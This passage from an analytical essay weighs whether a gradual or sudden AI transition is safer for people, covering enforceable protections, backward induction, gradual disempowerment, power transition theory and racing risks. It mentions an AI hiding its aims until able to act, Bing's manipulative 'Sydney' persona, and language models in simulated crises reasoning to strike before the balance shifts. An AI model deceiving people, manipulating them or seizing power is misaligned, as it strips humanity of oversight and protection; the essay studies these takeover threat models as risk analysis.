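The United States may also need to restrain itself only until its rivals catch up or find some other source of strength. Rivals that expect the lead to last two or three years have less to fear, and the United States has less to promise them. A rival that expects a jump to give the United States a permanent lead would need a promise of permanent restraint.

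## Can a gradual transition do as much harm?

A slow transition that ends with the same gap as a jump helps Ben only if it leaves him with something that still protects him in year eleven, when Ada is a thousand times ahead.

### What could outlast a growing gap

Ben might persuade the valley to protect his land by law. The law works only as long as the sheriff can make Ada obey it, and a sheriff who never gets stronger may be strong enough in year two but not in year ten. Legal rights survive a growing gap only if whoever enforces them keeps pace with the strongest agent. For people facing advanced AI, that probably means relying on other AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest developing AI delegates that would speak for people's interests and keep up with events. But people would need to be able to trust the delegates.

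Ben could also buy a share of Ada's farm that entitles him to 1 percent of her harvest. Her hundred acres yield 1,000 sacks a season at first, so he gets ten. Once she is a thousand times more productive, he gets 10,000, ten times what his own hundred acres are worth to him. His income now grows with the gap, but so does the amount Ada would gain by breaking the contract, so he still needs an enforcer. What people own also matters. England's landed aristocrats were in a very strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but they still lost power to entrepreneurs. People who own land but no part of the AI industry might also lose power.

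An AI that cares enough about people to give up a fixed share of its resources for them needs no enforcer, however wide the gap. But its concern has to survive every round of improvement, and people would find it very hard to correct a mistake once the AI was far ahead. Of these protections, only care can keep working as the gap grows indefinitely without something else having to grow too. A slow transition helps here mainly by giving people more time to check whether the AI really cares.

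Some chances to build protections disappear during the transition. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought suggest that machine-learning researchers could refuse as a group to work for companies that cross certain lines. They would lose most of that influence once AI could do their research.

### When everyone foresees the end

If both sides can see the gap will eventually make sharing pointless, they may stop sharing long before it does. Suppose Ada and Ben decide each year whether to respect each other's property or raid it. They get 3 each if both show respect and 1 each if both raid. If only one raids, the raider gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. These payoffs have the same proportions as Salib and Goldstein's. If there is no final year, a raider gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later year, because the victim stops cooperating.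 Both sides keep the peace if their patience, the weight they give next year's payoff relative to this year's, is at least 0.5.

Now suppose they both know that Ada will be strong enough to take everything in year ten. In year nine, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both raid. Since they expect this, they have nothing to lose by raiding in year eight either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier year. Cooperation therefore collapses in the first year, nine years before Ada is strong enough to take everything.

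Uncertainty about when cooperation will end can prevent the collapse. If Ada and Ben have a patience of 0.9 and see a 20 percent chance each year that cooperation will end before the next, they value next year's gains at 0.72 of this year's, which is still enough to keep them cooperating. They would stop if that chance were above about 44 percent. In theory, they would also stop at once if they knew a date by which cooperation had to end. In laboratory games with a known last round, however, people usually cooperate at first and stop near the end.

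More importantly, this reasoning applies only to sharing that depends on future rewards. If Ada buys flax because buying gains her more this season than raiding would, she will buy it in the last season too. An intermediate stage based on this kind of trade is much more stable than one based on promises.

Thompson's patient ruler, who taxes people because of what they will produce later, is less reliable. Suppose the ruler will be able to run the orchards without people by year ten, and an apple tree takes four years to pay for itself. Nobody plants trees after year six. The harvest then shrinks, so the ruler has less future tax to lose and may seize the orchards in year eight. People who foresee this stop planting after year four, which gives the ruler a reason to seize the orchards even earlier.

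### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose almost everything without anyone attacking them or breaking a contract. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people to function, and that AI could remove this dependence without a sudden gain in capability or a plot by AI systems.

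In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI can do a job better or more cheaply, a company that keeps people in that job loses business to one that doesn't. Workers who expect to be replaced have less reason to learn the skill, and employers have less reason to train them, which makes people easier to replace. As wages disappear, people have less to spend, and companies turn to other customers.

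The early stages of a gradual transition may look reassuring. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for some years and then collapse before AI can do every task. Workers' pay would be rising while they still had the power to bargain, so they might see little need to use it. This is a problem for step 4, which expects people to protect themselves during the intermediate stages.

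Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lives on oil revenue can more easily ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. AI could provide most of a government's revenue and also staff its police and army. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with AI weapons wouldn't have to worry about that.

Culture depends on people in a similar way. A harmful ideology can spread widely, but it usually dies out if it ruins the communities that adopt it. Once AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, an ideology could survive without human followers, which would weaken this limit on the harm it could do.

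Using one of these systems to repair another may not work. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would only shift the burden from the economy to the state, which faces the same pressures to replace people. Citizens would depend for money on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

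Kulveit and colleagues also discuss the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider how AI could bring back the world Thomas Malthus described, in which scarce resources limit the population. At first, AI systems mostly need things that people hardly use, such as silicon, and people benefit from cheaper goods. But each year AI gets better at turning energy and materials into more AI, while a person needs about as much food and space as before. As AI systems multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy, and people who own neither have to cut back. The population can fall without anyone starving if many couples decide they can't afford children.

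The speed of this process makes a great difference. Suppose a household spends 30 percent of its income on rent, food and energy, and its income grows by 3 percent a year. If the prices of these necessities rise by 20 percent a year, they take up its whole income in just under eight years. If the prices rise by 5 percent a year, this takes almost 63 years, which gives the household and its government much longer to respond.

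Landowners would benefit from the higher prices. A tax on land could compensate everyone else without reducing production, because the tax wouldn't change the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider forbidding people to sell certain resources to AI, which would create a kind of human reservation. The ban would be necessary because AI could outbid any human buyer and people might be too impatient to refuse. But neither measure would help if AI systems stopped respecting property rights.

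Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out opposition that could correct them, such as strikes, protests and new political parties. People also respond to what they expect, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI exists.

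This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and stop it. They answer that the pressures on each system make the others harder to use in defence. But Jedlička is right that trends rarely continue for decades without provoking a reaction. In a gradual transition, people might therefore notice their loss of influence while they can still reverse it. The transition still wouldn't be safe, since the reaction could be violent.

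Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many decisions AI makes in business and government, requiring human oversight of the important ones, and taxing AI's earnings. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them, and countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

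This is a strong argument that gradual change isn't safe, but a much weaker one that it is as bad as a jump. Most of the same pressures would exist after a jump, and people would have less time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues themselves point out that societies need years to develop "antibodies" to new dangers, as they did with spam and online radicalisation.

### Danger near equality

Slow change might be worse than a jump if the danger is greatest while two sides are about equally strong. According to *power transition theory*, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski put forward in 1958, a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes as strong as the dominant state. *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* explains that equal strength gives the challenger an opportunity to fight, and dissatisfaction makes it willing to do so.

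A faster rise shortens this period. Suppose the danger lasts while the challenger has between 80 and 120 percent of the dominant side's strength. If the challenger's relative strength grows by 2 percent a year, it spends about 20 years in that range. If its relative strength doubles every 3.6 months, it spends about two months there. If the chance of war is 1 percent for each year in that range, the total chance is about 19 percent for the slow rise and less than 0.2 percent for the fast one.

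But the example assumes that the yearly risk is the same however fast the rival rises. A side that expects a rival to overtake it quickly has more reason to attack first than one that expects to stay level for 20 years, although Krainin's result shows that a slow decline can also cause a preventive war. So a fast rise shortens the period near equality but probably makes each month of it more dangerous.

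The evidence for the theory is also disputed. *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* calls its empirical support impressive but criticises the theory's narrow scope and how researchers had measured dissatisfaction. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, find little support for it. They argue that power transitions are very rare, mostly peaceful, and more often the result of wars than the cause.

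Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, offers another explanation for why equally strong states seem to clash more often. Neighbouring states tend to become independent at about the same time and to develop in similar ways, so their relative strength changes little. Once Gibler accounts for the conditions in which states were founded, the link between equality and armed disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappears. Equality has no relationship with wars in that period either. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) still reports no consensus on whether disputes are more likely between equal or unequal states.

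The risk of preventive conflict may peak well before the two sides are equal. *Unfair fights*, a study of how states respond when a rival seeks nuclear weapons, finds that the risk is greatest when a much stronger power faces a weak but rising one. This fits the bargaining model, in which only a side that is still strong has much to lose by waiting. If the same holds for AI, people would be most tempted to attack while AI is still much weaker than they are. A sudden jump in capability doesn't avoid that stage if people expect the jump.

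A formal model in *Jihad over Centuries* (2022) gives the theory some support. The chance of conflict rises until the challenger is moderately stronger than the other side, then falls sharply as the challenger becomes much stronger. A much stronger challenger is more likely to make a demand that the other side accepts. But once the weaker side has given in, a second conflict is much more likely if the gap in strength is very large than if it is moderate. On this model, an agent that jumps far ahead might avoid a first war but face a greater risk of a later one.

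A gradual shift has another advantage if people can predict it. Kim and Morrow argue that the dominant side then meets the challenger's demands as the challenger grows stronger, so grievances can't build up and cause a major war. Concessions would also give the challenger more to lose, which raises its break-even chance. But humanity would give up a lot for this protection, because an AI that owned as much as humanity would have received half of everything.

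Language models playing the part of states also behave as the theory predicts. In simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), aggressors escalated faster when one side was rising and the other declining. In every such game, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance changed. But Claude explained one of its decisions by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. The result therefore shows how models respond to that description, and is little evidence that real states or AI systems would behave the same way.

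### A fast transition that goes well

Gopal Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that a fast takeoff could be less disruptive than a slow one. The speed of takeoff is how quickly AI gets more intelligent, and the rest of the world needn't change as quickly, even though the phrase "intelligence explosion" makes people imagine chaos. A more intelligent system would understand the world better and act more skillfully. If its designers had got its values right and those values stayed stable, it would make changes more carefully than a system of moderate intelligence.

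This is plausible but limited. An AI that cared about Ben could become a thousand times more capable overnight and still spend ten years introducing its inventions to the valley. In a slow takeoff, people and mediocre AI systems would make many more of the decisions and would presumably make more mistakes.

This argument depends on the AI being well designed, however, and Sarma accepts that a slow takeoff may let people step in if the first systems have serious flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-designed AI causes 1 unit of harm in a fast takeoff and 5 in a slow one, while a flawed AI causes 100 in a fast takeoff and 40 in a slow one. The fast takeoff is better only if the chance of a good design is above about 94 percent. The threshold would be higher if a slow takeoff also improved the odds of a good design.

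Good design also leaves open how to settle conflicts between people. Sarma gives the example of two people who each want an apple. An AI can satisfy both if there are two apples, but it may have to disappoint somebody if there is only one. A fast takeoff might produce more apples sooner, but it would also leave people less time to agree on who should decide when there aren't enough.

### Time to learn from mistakes

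The case for slowness assumes that AI systems will fail in small ways before they fail in large ones. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to present itself as a character called Sydney, which was emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile or manipulative. It did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent this behaviour. But stories about Sydney ended up in the training data for later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of instructions could bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from another company.

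People learned something from Sydney because the failure was obvious, did little harm and was easy to trace to a particular model. They would get no such lesson from an AI that hid its aims until it could act on them, even in a slow takeoff. It would also be hard to learn from a failure if thousands of companies shared responsibility for it, as might happen with gradual disempowerment.

Even a clear lesson is useful only if people can act on it in time. Suppose it takes 18 months to understand a failure and introduce a rule to prevent it. If capability doubles every seven months, the rule will apply to systems about six times as capable as the one that failed. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, they will be 32 times as capable, and the rule may no longer suit them.

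Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that a slower takeoff also lets researchers build on one another's results, whereas in a fast one many would have to work on the problem at once. They recommend steering towards a slow takeoff while aiming safety research at a fast one. An extra researcher matters more if few others will have time to help. Adding one researcher to a hundred increases the total by 1 percent, compared with 0.01 percent when there are already ten thousand.

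MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how haste could affect political decisions. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and ask what would have happened if the events after 1925 had happened ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours to decide, the United States would have taken a much riskier course.

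If everything sped up tenfold, including people, the same events would just happen sooner. But people can't think ten times as fast, so it would be as if technology advanced at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Elections would still be years apart, and treaties would still take years to negotiate. AI advisers could help, but officials would need time to learn to trust them, and some government departments can't yet use the best models because of security rules.

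This supports the claim that speed is harmful even if no agent gets ahead of the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that the faster century would be worse overall, since cures and wealth would arrive sooner too. They worry that people may not react to a transition that happens in modest steps. To avoid this, governments could agree in advance to begin emergency measures at a set trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

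One suggestion for slowing the most dangerous years is to speed up some AI progress now. If developers find the easy software improvements early, AI will have fewer left to find once it starts improving itself, and the fastest period of progress may be less extreme. This could well be true, but speeding up now leaves people less time to prepare, and nobody knows how many improvements would remain.

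### More time for racing and misuse

A slow takeoff gives developers and governments more time to race, and criminals and dictators more time to use AI that is dangerous but not yet all-powerful. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's post notes that several competing powers could start arms races and wars that a quick victory by one group would prevent, although competition might leave more people with a say.

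Suppose that each of five developers has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 5 percent over a one-year takeoff and about 39 percent over a ten-year one. If people learn from mistakes quickly enough to halve the yearly risk every year, the ten-year figure falls to just under 10 percent. That is still about five percentage points higher than in the one-year takeoff, so the slower takeoff would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of a disastrous jump by at least that much. If racing between developers made the yearly risk rise, the reduction would have to be much larger.

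Competition could increase the risk. Developers that skip safety checks can pull ahead, and careful ones may lower their standards to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect some new technologies to favour blackmail, because a group that doesn't mind dying can credibly threaten to release an engineered virus, while a government that values its citizens can't. A gradual transition would also help such groups by giving them more time.

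A slow transition can also reward a country for grabbing resources, even without violence. Russia expanded its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and still benefits from the land. A country that reached the asteroids and the Sun's energy first could turn a temporary lead in technology into a huge and lasting lead in resources, without taking anything others owned. Since a leader can gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow transition, other countries would need to have rules in place about who may claim those resources before the leader could reach them.

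Racing would be less of a problem if one cautious country or alliance had a large enough lead to slow down and still stay ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that rivals might accept such a lead if the leader could credibly promise to share power and wealth with them. But the lead is itself an efficiency gap, so the promise would face the commitment problem.
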